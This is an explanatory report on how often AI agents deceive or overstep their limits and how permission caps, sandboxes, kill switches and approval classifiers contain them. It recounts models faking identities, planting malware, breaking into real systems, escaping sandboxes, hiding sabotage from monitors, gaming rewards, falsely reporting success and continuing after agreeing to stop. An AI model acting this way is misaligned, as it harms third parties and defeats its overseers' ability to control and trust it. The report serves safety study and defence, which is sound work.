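Anthropic ran the experiment that comes closest to measuring severe behaviour after Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, was responsible for the most serious of the four security incidents that the company disclosed in 2026. It built a simulated security exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. It then counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting malicious software or breaking into someone else's system.

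Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. A second set of tests gave models ordinary technical tasks that they could not complete without probing or crossing the boundary of their test environment. The table shows the results of both sets of tests.

| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to cross the boundary |
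|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The fall from about 80% to 30% looks less impressive when compared with the older models. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in only about a fifth of runs, so the rate rose steeply before it fell, and Opus 5 did no better than those two models. Attempts to cross the boundary did become rarer in the newest models. But the comparison is less controlled than a training experiment, because the models differ in many ways besides their alignment training.

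Still, this result is more informative about large losses than a general deception rate would be, because it counts only severe actions. The newer models' rates were about 60% lower, which shows that severe misbehaviour can become less common. The remaining cases were still severe, and Anthropic did not report whether they were less severe than those of Mythos 5. A faked identity counts the same as a break-in, and the count combines deception with other kinds of harm.

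In every run where a model took a severely harmful action, it seemed to believe that part of the situation was fake. In about three-quarters of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the computer systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. The two newer models concluded such things less often, and were less likely to act harmfully when they did.

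Evaluation awareness seems to bias measured rates of misbehaviour both up and down. Models in the anti-scheming study behaved better when they suspected a test of their alignment, so the measured rate may be too low. In Anthropic's simulation, the rate may be too high because models behaved badly when they thought nobody real could be hurt. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke misbehaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often similar situations arise in normal use. But a model can also mistake a real environment for a simulation, and Mythos 5 had called the real internet a simulation during the original incident.

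Anthropic also replayed the incidents, stopping each recording just before a harmful step and letting another model choose what to do next. Opus 5 declined every time at one such point in the Mythos 5 incident, but almost never in an incident that had involved an internal research model. Mythos 5.1 was more consistent, declining about 75% to 85% of the time in each of three incidents. These replays covered a single step and made a model continue from another model's actions, so they are a poor guide to how often it would start such a sequence itself. They do show that an average can hide large differences between incidents. A developer that had tested Opus 5 only on the Mythos 5 incident would have thought the problem was solved.

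One Anthropic test measured how badly each model twisted evidence or rules to justify its preferred action, not just how often. Each model went through 12 scenarios five times, and each run was scored from 1 to 10, with higher scores being worse. This behaviour is closer to self-deception than to deceiving someone else, although it can mislead a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. More than half of the newer models' runs got the best possible score, and very bad scores became rarer, though a few runs still got them.

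### Fewer serious flags

Developers also publish comparisons between each new model and the last. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' programming tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Misaligned behaviour is a broader category than deception, but this comparison does focus on the more serious cases. As with the replication test, a count of serious cases does not measure their average harm.

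The fall in flags is also harder to interpret because Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. It has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. If the flags depended partly on that reasoning, some of the fall could reflect behaviour that the monitor missed. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and sometimes conceal sabotage. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI asked for evasion, so it shows more about Astra's abilities than its tendencies. OpenAI's other alignment tests suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

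### GPT-6.1 Astra and the return of deception

An improvement in one model may not carry over to the next. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Drawing on the Wall Street Journal, Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the new model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking with the user.

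The press reports give no rates, so the size of the increase is unknown, and they don't show whether individual deceptions were worse. A false account of a completed task could conceal anything from a skipped spelling check to an unauthorised payment. An agent that both exceeds its permission and misreports its actions is particularly worrying, because the false report may keep its employer from undoing the damage in time.

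The regression may be connected to the model becoming more useful. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a difficult balance between letting an agent push through obstacles and keeping it within its limits. It seems that training agents to stop and ask can make them less useful, as caps do.

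According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI plans to investigate the cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, while keeping the same underlying model for later versions. OpenAI's tests caught the deception before release. However, a company that replaces its agent every few months cannot assume that last year's deception rate still applies, whereas its bank's transfer limit stays the same whichever model it uses.

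### When training makes behaviour worse

Training meant to improve honesty can go wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview. The company had introduced a reward for honesty, and the model kept exploiting it by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. A test that counted caveats as honesty would have recorded this as an improvement.

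In reward hacking, a model earns rewards without doing what its developer wanted. To see how much harm this could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks with flaws that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model misbehaved more severely than any of the released Anthropic models it was compared with. It tampered with its own reward, attacked other systems and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring in order to cheat.

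All 80 flawed tasks came from Anthropic's real training material. During a review in the spring, the company flagged more than 10% of the tasks then in use for problems, including broken instructions and opportunities to cheat, and put them back only after fixing them. Training can therefore raise or lower the severity of deception as well as its rate. A developer that adds honesty training without removing rewards for cheating may reduce ordinary deception while teaching its model to take larger risks.

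Anthropic later tested the cheating model in a simplified version of an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on the AI company Hugging Face. That model attacked in 38% of runs, while the eight ordinary Claude models in the same comparison never did.

### How many clean tests are enough

A result of zero is reassuring only if there were enough runs. If a model fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes all n of them is

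(1 − p)^n

A tester can reject a value of p with 95% confidence if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving gives, for large n,

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A thousand clean trials support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. For the cheating model's result of 38%, Anthropic's chart shows a margin of error from about 26% to 52%, roughly what 50 runs would give. If the ordinary models had a similar number of runs, their perfect record is still compatible with an attack rate of up to about 6%.

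The payments agent deceives in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. Even if the company ran 54,000 trials, as many as OpenAI simulated, and found no deception, it could conclude only that the rate was below 1 in 18,000, less than a twofold improvement. Showing a thirtyfold improvement, to 1 in 300,000, would take about 900,000 trials without deception, and showing a rate below 1 in a million would take about 3 million.

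To be likely to pass, the model would also have to deceive considerably less often than the claimed rate. A model that deceives exactly once in a million tasks has only a 5% chance of completing 3 million trials without a failure. If it fails once, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total to support the same claim.

Ruinous deceptions are even harder to rule out than deceptions in general. With a tail index of 0.8, the payments agent causes a loss above $10 million about once in 16 million tasks. The company would need about 48 million clean trials to show that the risk was no higher than this. If such a loss were possible in only 1% of the agent's tasks, and the company knew which ones, it could test only those and would need about 480,000 trials.

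Repeating the same test does not solve the problem, because the runs may not be independent. Anthropic's graded test had 60 runs but only 12 scenarios. If every run had been clean, the formula would have put the failure rate below 5%. But if the model always behaved the same way in a given scenario, there would be only 12 independent trials, and the true share of scenarios that cause failures could be as high as 22%.

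The trials must also resemble the model's work in deployment, and the model must not behave differently because it recognises them as tests. OpenAI amended the Astra report a few days after publication to warn that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The length of the trials is another obstacle. The runs that led to Anthropic's security incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and 3 million trials of 10 hours each would add up to more than 3,400 years of continuous running, which the developer could divide among as many copies of the model as it could afford.

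## Tests of permission limits, reversibility, containment and human approval

A few attempted transfers will show whether a bank's transfer limit works in ordinary conditions. It is harder to test whether a limit still holds when the agent lies or keeps looking for a way around it.

### Permission limits

Under the principle of least privilege, security engineers give each user or program only the access its work requires. To apply this to a payments agent, a company lists the records and tools the job needs and gives the agent an account that can reach only those. The system that holds the records checks each of the agent's requests against the account's permissions and refuses any that the permissions don't cover. If the account also has a spending limit, the bank rejects any payment that is too large or would push the total for the day or month too high.

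These checks happen outside the model, so they work the same way whatever the agent says. But people also give agents limits in ordinary language, such as "do not pay more than $100,000 without asking". Unlike the bank's limit, which caps payments, an instruction like this leaves the agent able to make a larger payment without asking. At best, it makes large unauthorised payments less frequent.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents go beyond what their instructions allow. They collected 44 real cases of this and built 286 test tasks from them. In one, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts sensitive code there from the user's account. The researchers designed each task so that the forbidden actions were possible but unnecessary.

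Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, attempted every task in three agent frameworks and at two levels of reasoning effort, for 6,864 runs in total. They overstepped their limits in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, framework and effort to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, and combinations that completed more tasks were no better at staying within their limits. Ordinary pressures in the task led to more overstepping than planted malicious instructions (23.5% against 17.6% in matched tasks).

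In 91 matched pairs of tasks, the agents overstepped written limits almost as often when doing so would directly harm someone's safety or privacy (17.9% of runs) as when it would not (20.8%), and the difference is small enough to be chance. This weakens the hope that agents will respect a written limit when the damage would be greatest, although the test compared harm with no harm, not small losses with large ones.

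The 19.2% comes from tasks that recreate situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so it is not a rate for everyday work. It may also leave out some overstepping, because Zhang and colleagues looked only for actions they had specified in advance. An agent can also overstep openly, so the figure is not a rate of deception. Still, if the payments company's $100,000 cap were only an instruction, and the agent ignored it 19.2% of the time, the cap's benefit at α = 0.8 would fall from 36-fold to about fivefold.

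An agent can also lose track of an instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent began deleting emails without approval, apparently because the inbox was so large that it lost the instruction to wait while condensing its working memory. Read-only access to the inbox would have prevented the deletions.

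Even with an enforced limit, an agent still has to judge whose instructions to follow. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) added up to four hazards to each of 618 tasks in simulated everyday apps. The hazards were a message from someone with no authority to change the task, a planted malicious instruction, a prompt to make changes in an app the task did not require, and an error that left it unclear whether an action had gone through. With all the hazards present, the average pass rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest, fell from 96.6% to 56.0%.

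The messages from people without authority did the most damage, causing agents to fail 42.2% of the tasks they would otherwise have completed. A colleague without authority might tell a company's payments agent to send a supplier's $40,000 to a different account. The payment is below the bank's $100,000 limit, so the bank accepts it. The limit restricts the size of each loss but doesn't prevent this one, and someone who controls the agent's instructions could repeat the payment.

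Users also loosen tight permissions because they are a nuisance. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks before it runs a command. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules letting some commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% of users had allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that allowed nearly as much. A company that assesses its agents by their original permissions may therefore think a cap is still in place after its staff have removed it.

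### Reversibility

A company can undo or stop an agent's actions in several ways. With staging, the agent changes a copy, and staff compare it with the original before they replace anything. With backups, the company saves the original where the agent cannot reach it. With delayed execution, the agent's order waits in a queue for a fixed time, during which staff can cancel it. These methods reduce the severity of deceptions but not their frequency, and they help only if somebody discovers the problem in time.

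Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on discovery. Suppose the company holds each payment for h days, staff take d days on average to discover a bad one, and discovery is equally likely at any moment. The chance that the money leaves before anyone notices is then

e^(−h/d)

If discovery takes five days on average, a one-day hold stops 18% of bad payments and a five-day hold stops 63%. If the agent hides what it did and discovery takes 30 days, the same holds stop only 3% and 15%. To stop 90% in that case, the company would have to hold payments for 69 days (2.3 times the average discovery time), which few suppliers would accept. A delay that works well against honest errors may therefore do little against deception.

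False reports of success are common enough to matter. Lia and Dipta found that agents claimed success on an unfinished task, or claimed an action they had never taken, in 27.4% of runs without hazards and 61.4% of runs with all of them. The share of failed runs rose by nearly the same proportion, from 30.5% to 68.7%, so the hazards probably gave agents more failures to misreport without making them more likely to misreport each one. Some of the false claims may have been honest mistakes, but either way, once an agent marks a payment as correct, staff have little reason to check it again while they can still cancel it.

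Some effects are permanent even when the action is easy to reverse. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI asked it to find a faster way of training a small language model, the task in a public contest, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The contest's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its environment, then followed the contest's instructions.

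OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen and used the method. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.7. The disclosure did little harm because it concerned a training method. The model published it openly, so this was disobedience more than deception. If the model had published patients' medical records, taking them down just as quickly would have helped just as little.

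A company has to judge reversibility by an action's effects, which are harder to see than the action itself. Anthropic's figure of 0.8% for irreversible actions would be too low if some actions that looked harmless disclosed information.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of staging, backups or delays against a deceptive agent. Their drawbacks are clearer, since delays slow honest work as well as dishonest work and do no good until someone inspects the staged copy.

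### Containment and the ability to stop an agent

A company usually contains an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can reach the internet or the company's live systems only through routes the company has approved. This limits the harm deception can do without making it rarer. Anthropic believes the four break-ins by its models would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

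How well a sandbox contains a model depends partly on the model. OpenAI's earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, while the long-running model often kept trying. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of finding a gap. A model that stops after ten attempts has about a 1% chance of escaping, while one that makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance. A company that tested its sandbox with last year's agent could badly underestimate how likely a more persistent one is to escape.

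The long-running model also got past a security scanner while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. It told its user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was circumventing the scanner. OpenAI concluded from such cases that checking actions one at a time is not enough, because each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not. The company added a monitor that reviews everything the model has done so far and can pause the session and alert the user.

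Pausing an agent requires a reliable way to stop it. Yue could not stop OpenClaw from her phone and had to run to her computer. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping models used in its research. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. Every research job that uses an AI agent needs an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that the job is safe to run. When the job starts, its code obtains an ID from Control Room.
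2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the software that runs the model. That software checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
3. If a monitoring system decides to stop the job, it sends the ID to Control Room, which then refuses all the job's further requests.

Shutdown does not depend on the job's own code responding to an order, because the code stops receiving output from the model. If Control Room breaks down, the system denies every request until Control Room is working again.

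The whole process takes at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives the instruction. The delay occurs because the system briefly stores recent permissions to handle the number of requests, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. The 35 seconds exclude the time needed to notice the problem and decide what to do. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that in one training run in September, a monitor detected that a model had got past its internet restrictions and a staff member acknowledged the alert, but the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

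The payments agent carries out about two tasks a minute. If it began misdirecting $100,000 in every task, it could send about one such payment in 35 seconds, 57 in half an hour and 285 in two and a half hours. Stopping it in 35 seconds would limit the loss to roughly $100,000, compared with $28.5 million if the stop took two and a half hours, as it did in September. A fast stop doesn't prevent the first payment, so it works best alongside a cap on the size of each payment. Stopping the agent also prevents further deceptions it would have attempted, which lowers the rate of deception.

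All of this depends on a monitor or a person detecting that something is wrong, which takes longer when the agent is deceptive. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying job may keep running after it loses access to the model, so a program the agent had already started could still finish. OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room's performance or said how often false alarms have stopped legitimate jobs.

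Control Room also works only where the software running the model checks with it. Large AI systems run on many computers, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that they have no single off switch. Researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

### Human approval

When an action needs human approval, the agent prepares it and pauses. The software shows the action to a person, often with the agent's explanation, and carries it out only if the person agrees. Whether this prevents or caps losses depends on how carefully the person reviews the request and how much of the truth it shows.

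Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the agent's requests, and the company later put the figure at 97%. Most requests are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, but it helps explain why they might become careless. Reviewers who have approved hundreds of harmless commands learn that reading them closely almost never changes the answer, and they may stop doing it, a problem known as approval fatigue.

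Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they believed was an ordinary coding study. At one point in each session, the software replaced a routine request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers had none of their own code or data at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace manual approval with an automatic check. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half. For the payments company, if approval missed 86% of bad payments, the cap would reduce expected loss at α = 0.8 by only about 13%,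 instead of by a factor of 36.

Users seem to pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of its requests to run individual commands. Some of those rejections were probably matters of taste, since a programmer may dislike a safe plan. A deceptive agent could also get an innocent plan approved and then do something else.

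As users gain experience, many stop approving each step. In Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy, new users let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Watching and interrupting may be a sensible way to supervise work that a programmer can undo, but an interruption comes too late once a payment has been sent.

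An agent can also decide when to ask for approval. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing a task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, and the rest did so in 21.6%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the framework and the type of task, but it doesn't show that asking caused the better behaviour. The user in these tests was another AI model, which never tired and had instructions to refuse every unauthorised proposal. A deceptive agent would have reason not to ask, so a company should have its software require approval for certain actions instead of leaving the choice to the agent.

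Even a careful reviewer can be deceived if they rely on the agent's account of its own action. For example, an agent might ask a manager to approve $40,000 for invoice 4471 and say that the purchasing department has confirmed delivery. If that claim is false, the manager could read the request carefully and still approve it. To discover the deception, the manager would have to check the purchasing department's records, which takes longer than approving the request.

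### Automatic approval

Auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, gives most of the reviewer's work to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow each action. It works in several steps:

1. Actions that only read information go ahead, as do changes to files within the project, which programmers can review and undo.
2. Other actions go to a fast filter, which gives a yes-or-no answer and tends to block when in doubt.
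3. If the filter objects, the classifier reasons about the action more carefully and makes the final decision.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and tool results from the classifier's input, leaving only what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do. This prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision, and in Anthropic's tests the classifier performed worse when the explanations were included. However, the classifier can't tell whether a detail came from a real record or the agent made it up. A similar classifier for payments could detect that the agent was about to send $40,000 to a supplier, but not whether the invoice existed.

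Estimates of how much auto mode misses vary widely with the actions tested. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study, used deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but the scope or risk of the action was not. The figures in the last row of the table come from BestHub's summary of that study, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions in the test | Share missed |
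|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 86% |
| Auto mode | The same 1,053 commands | 11% |
| Auto mode, early version | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, early version | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 17% |
| Auto mode, independent test | 142 actions in ambiguous tasks | 81% |

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. This may be why the ambiguous tasks were so much harder. The 81% also depends on which actions another AI model classed as dangerous, with some human checking, and the study used an older Claude model. A company should not assume that either figure applies to its own agent, but it should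 expect a much higher leak probability when instructions are vague.

Adding a tired person to an automatic check helps very little. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, and people blocked only six of those it allowed. Together they would have caught 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

Anthropic also studied severity in real use by having a model grade the harm, from 0 to 10, in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A score of 7 meant something like deleting records from a live database. Harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode, and auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity examined. However, users had chosen their own mode and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Inside Anthropic, auto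 mode also averted the kind of rare, large loss that a cap is meant to prevent, when it stopped an agent that was about to delete computing resources that were training models on hundreds of processors.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks designed to get past it. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across Apollo's attacks, including a set that Anthropic had not seen. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is consistent with the experiment, because someone who reviews three important changes a week is less likely to develop approval fatigue than someone who reviews 50 commands in an afternoon.

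### Testing safeguards on past failures

Anthropic and OpenAI have both checked whether newer safeguards would have stopped past failures. Anthropic ran its safeguards on the records of the three main incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems. The cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which block dangerous hacking activity, would have stopped all three incidents, and auto mode would have stopped two. New monitors that block actions as they happen also caught the behaviour reliably, unlike the monitor that Mythos 5's reasoning misled.

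Three successes out of three are encouraging but prove little. A safeguard that stopped only 37% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of stopping three in a row. The incidents also came from the same outside partner's exercises, so future failures may differ from them more than they differ from one another. A recording also can't show what the model would have done after the block, and a persistent model might have tried something else.

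OpenAI dealt with this last problem by testing the long-running model again, with the new safeguards active, in a small set of situations where it had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. The company did not publish the number of runs or the share of misaligned actions the safeguards caught. The model did not always attempt the same misbehaviour the second time, so some situations may not have tested the safeguards.

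When the aim is to limit the worst losses, the severity of the actions a safeguard misses matters more than their number. A safeguard can miss a fifth of trivial actions and still be an excellent cap if it catches every serious one, but missing only 1% of actions may make it useless if that 1% includes the ruinous ones. OpenAI's result would be very good news if its judgements of severity are right. One of its examples raises some doubt about them, because the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the outcome was harmless partly by luck. A company deciding where to set a cap would want to know how much damage the command could have done.

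OpenAI restored limited internal access to the model several weeks before publishing the report in July 2026 and had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in that time, but a few weeks of limited use cannot rule out a serious circumvention that happens once a year.

### What the limits cost

Monitoring has the clearest published overhead. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began monitoring all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of the then unreleased Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that this adds roughly 20% to the computing used for monitored inference (running the models). If a company monitored a tenth of its inference, the overhead would be about 2% of its total inference computing. OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its inference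 it monitors and says it will not pass the cost on to customers.

The delays may have been a greater burden than the computing. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. In a separate account of its safeguards, OpenAI said securing its research environments had required substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Anthropic, even an ordinary sandbox needs its own configuration for each new capability, and any task that requires network access breaks the isolation.

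Automatic approval interrupts people less. The early version of auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, or about 40 actions. But if one action in 10,000 were dangerous, roughly 98% of all blocks would be false alarms. Sending each one to a person would soon produce approval fatigue again, which is a good reason to have the agent try a safer method first. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though more productive teams may have been quicker to adopt it.

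Human approval is expensive for the payments company because nearly all of its agent's tasks end in an irreversible payment. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each of a million payments a year, that takes about 8,300 hours and costs $417,000 at $50 an hour. Suppose the reviewers catch 13.6% of the bad payments, the same rate as Anthropic's testers, and limit the loss from those to $100,000. If α is 1.1, this saves about $86,000 a year, far less than it costs. If α is 0.8 and losses are capped at $1 billion, it saves about $900,000, so review is worth its cost even though it misses most bad payments. In both cases, the company could do much better by having reviewers examine only the largest payments, with enough time to check each against the original invoice.

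## Incidents of 2025 and 2026: what failed and what limited the harm

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases in which AI agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing. The count comes from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, whose own tally is over 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside organisation.

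The table covers eleven cases, including one from 2025, with the same four questions for each. Many happened in security exercises, in which a model has to break into a target computer and retrieve secret information.

| Case | Was anyone deceived? | What failed? | What limited the loss? | How long did discovery take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit agent deletes a database, July 2025 | The user received a false statement, possibly an honest error | An instruction to change nothing | A rollback | The user noticed quickly |
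| Claude Mythos 5 publishes malicious software | Arguably those who installed it | Isolation from the internet | The software repository removed it within an hour, and the session timed out | Until a search in July 2026 |
| Anthropic's internal research model breaks into a company | No known deception | Isolation | The model recognised a real company and stopped | Until the same search |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | No known deception | Isolation | Unclear | Until the same search |
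| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems, January 2026 | No known deception | Isolation, and the model could not abort its task | Unclear | About seven months |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | The agents wanted to cheat an automated grader | Isolation and monitoring | Very little | About eight days from the start of the attack |
| Mythos 5 in a UK government test | Reportedly, through false identities | The model's own restraint, since it had internet access by design | A person refused its code | Unclear |
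| OpenAI agent reaches Australia's Medicare portal | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI told Australia after 84 days |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip, July 2026 | No, because no investigator read it | Instructions that did not rule out sending forms | A spam filter | 72 days |
| OpenAI agent agrees to stop, then continues, autumn 2026 | Apparently a researcher | Isolation and an order to stop | Unclear | Unclear |
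| OpenAI agent writes scripts to copy email, autumn 2026 | No | Possibly the model's training | The agent never ran them | OpenAI disclosed it a few weeks later |

In three of these cases, outsiders limited the loss with ordinary defences they had not built for that agent. In two others, the agent stopped of its own accord. The AI companies' safeguards did little at the time, apart from Replit's rollback and the time limit on Mythos 5's session.

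### A false statement about recovery

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. The customer, the software investor Jason Lemkin, had told it not to change anything. He reported that the agent then told him he could not recover the data, but he tried a rollback anyway and it worked.

The agent had nothing obvious to gain from the false statement, so it may have been an honest mistake. But a deceptive agent could defeat a cap with the same kind of statement, because a backup limits a loss only if somebody uses it. A customer who took the agent at its word would have given up on data that was still there. Companies that rely on backups should attempt recovery even if the agent says it won't work.

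### Anthropic's four incidents and the question of concealment

Anthropic told its models they had no internet access during the security exercises. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with the company's testing partner left the environments connected. Anthropic says neither it nor the partner knew this, and that its prompts set no limits on where a model could look for the secret information. The company has since acknowledged that it relied largely on a single layer of defence.

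Mythos 5 went furthest, spending most of its session trying to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. At one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number it needed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used access it gained from one of them to enter a security company's live database. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them. The victims' own precautions and some luck therefore kept the loss small.

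According to Anthropic, Claude concealed nothing in the four incidents, but an AI can leave a full record for its developer and still deceive someone else. A malicious package misleads anyone who installs it thinking it is ordinary software, so the upload arguably counts as deception.

It is harder to say whether Mythos 5 was honest about what it believed. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

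The company also paused the recorded session at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when it was told that operators would not read them, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time. Anthropic points out that contradictory answers cannot all be honest, but it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

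Stronger evidence that the target was real changed what the model said more than what it did. In replays starting just before it committed to the upload, signs of a real network raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live stopped it from uploading the package as originally planned, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of runs.

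Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5 which systems were part of the exercise. It stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if the model had taken three turns since the reminder. The original session lasted more than 1,800 actions, so a written limit at the start would probably have had little effect by the end, whereas an enforced limit doesn't weaken over time.

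Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In replays with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it was significantly less likely to go ahead. Information about permission seems to have influenced Opus 4.7 much more than signs of a real network influenced Mythos 5.

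### Tasks with no way to finish

In two of Anthropic's incidents, the model could neither complete its task nor abandon it. In one, the research model's target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for it and, according to Fortune (2026), scanned roughly 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application. It stopped once it recognised that the company was real.

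The model might easily have continued. When Anthropic replayed the session from that point, the model backed down within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have taken about 120 actions to reach an even chance of stopping. Anthropic isn't sure the chances are independent, and if they are closely linked, the attack could have gone on indefinitely.

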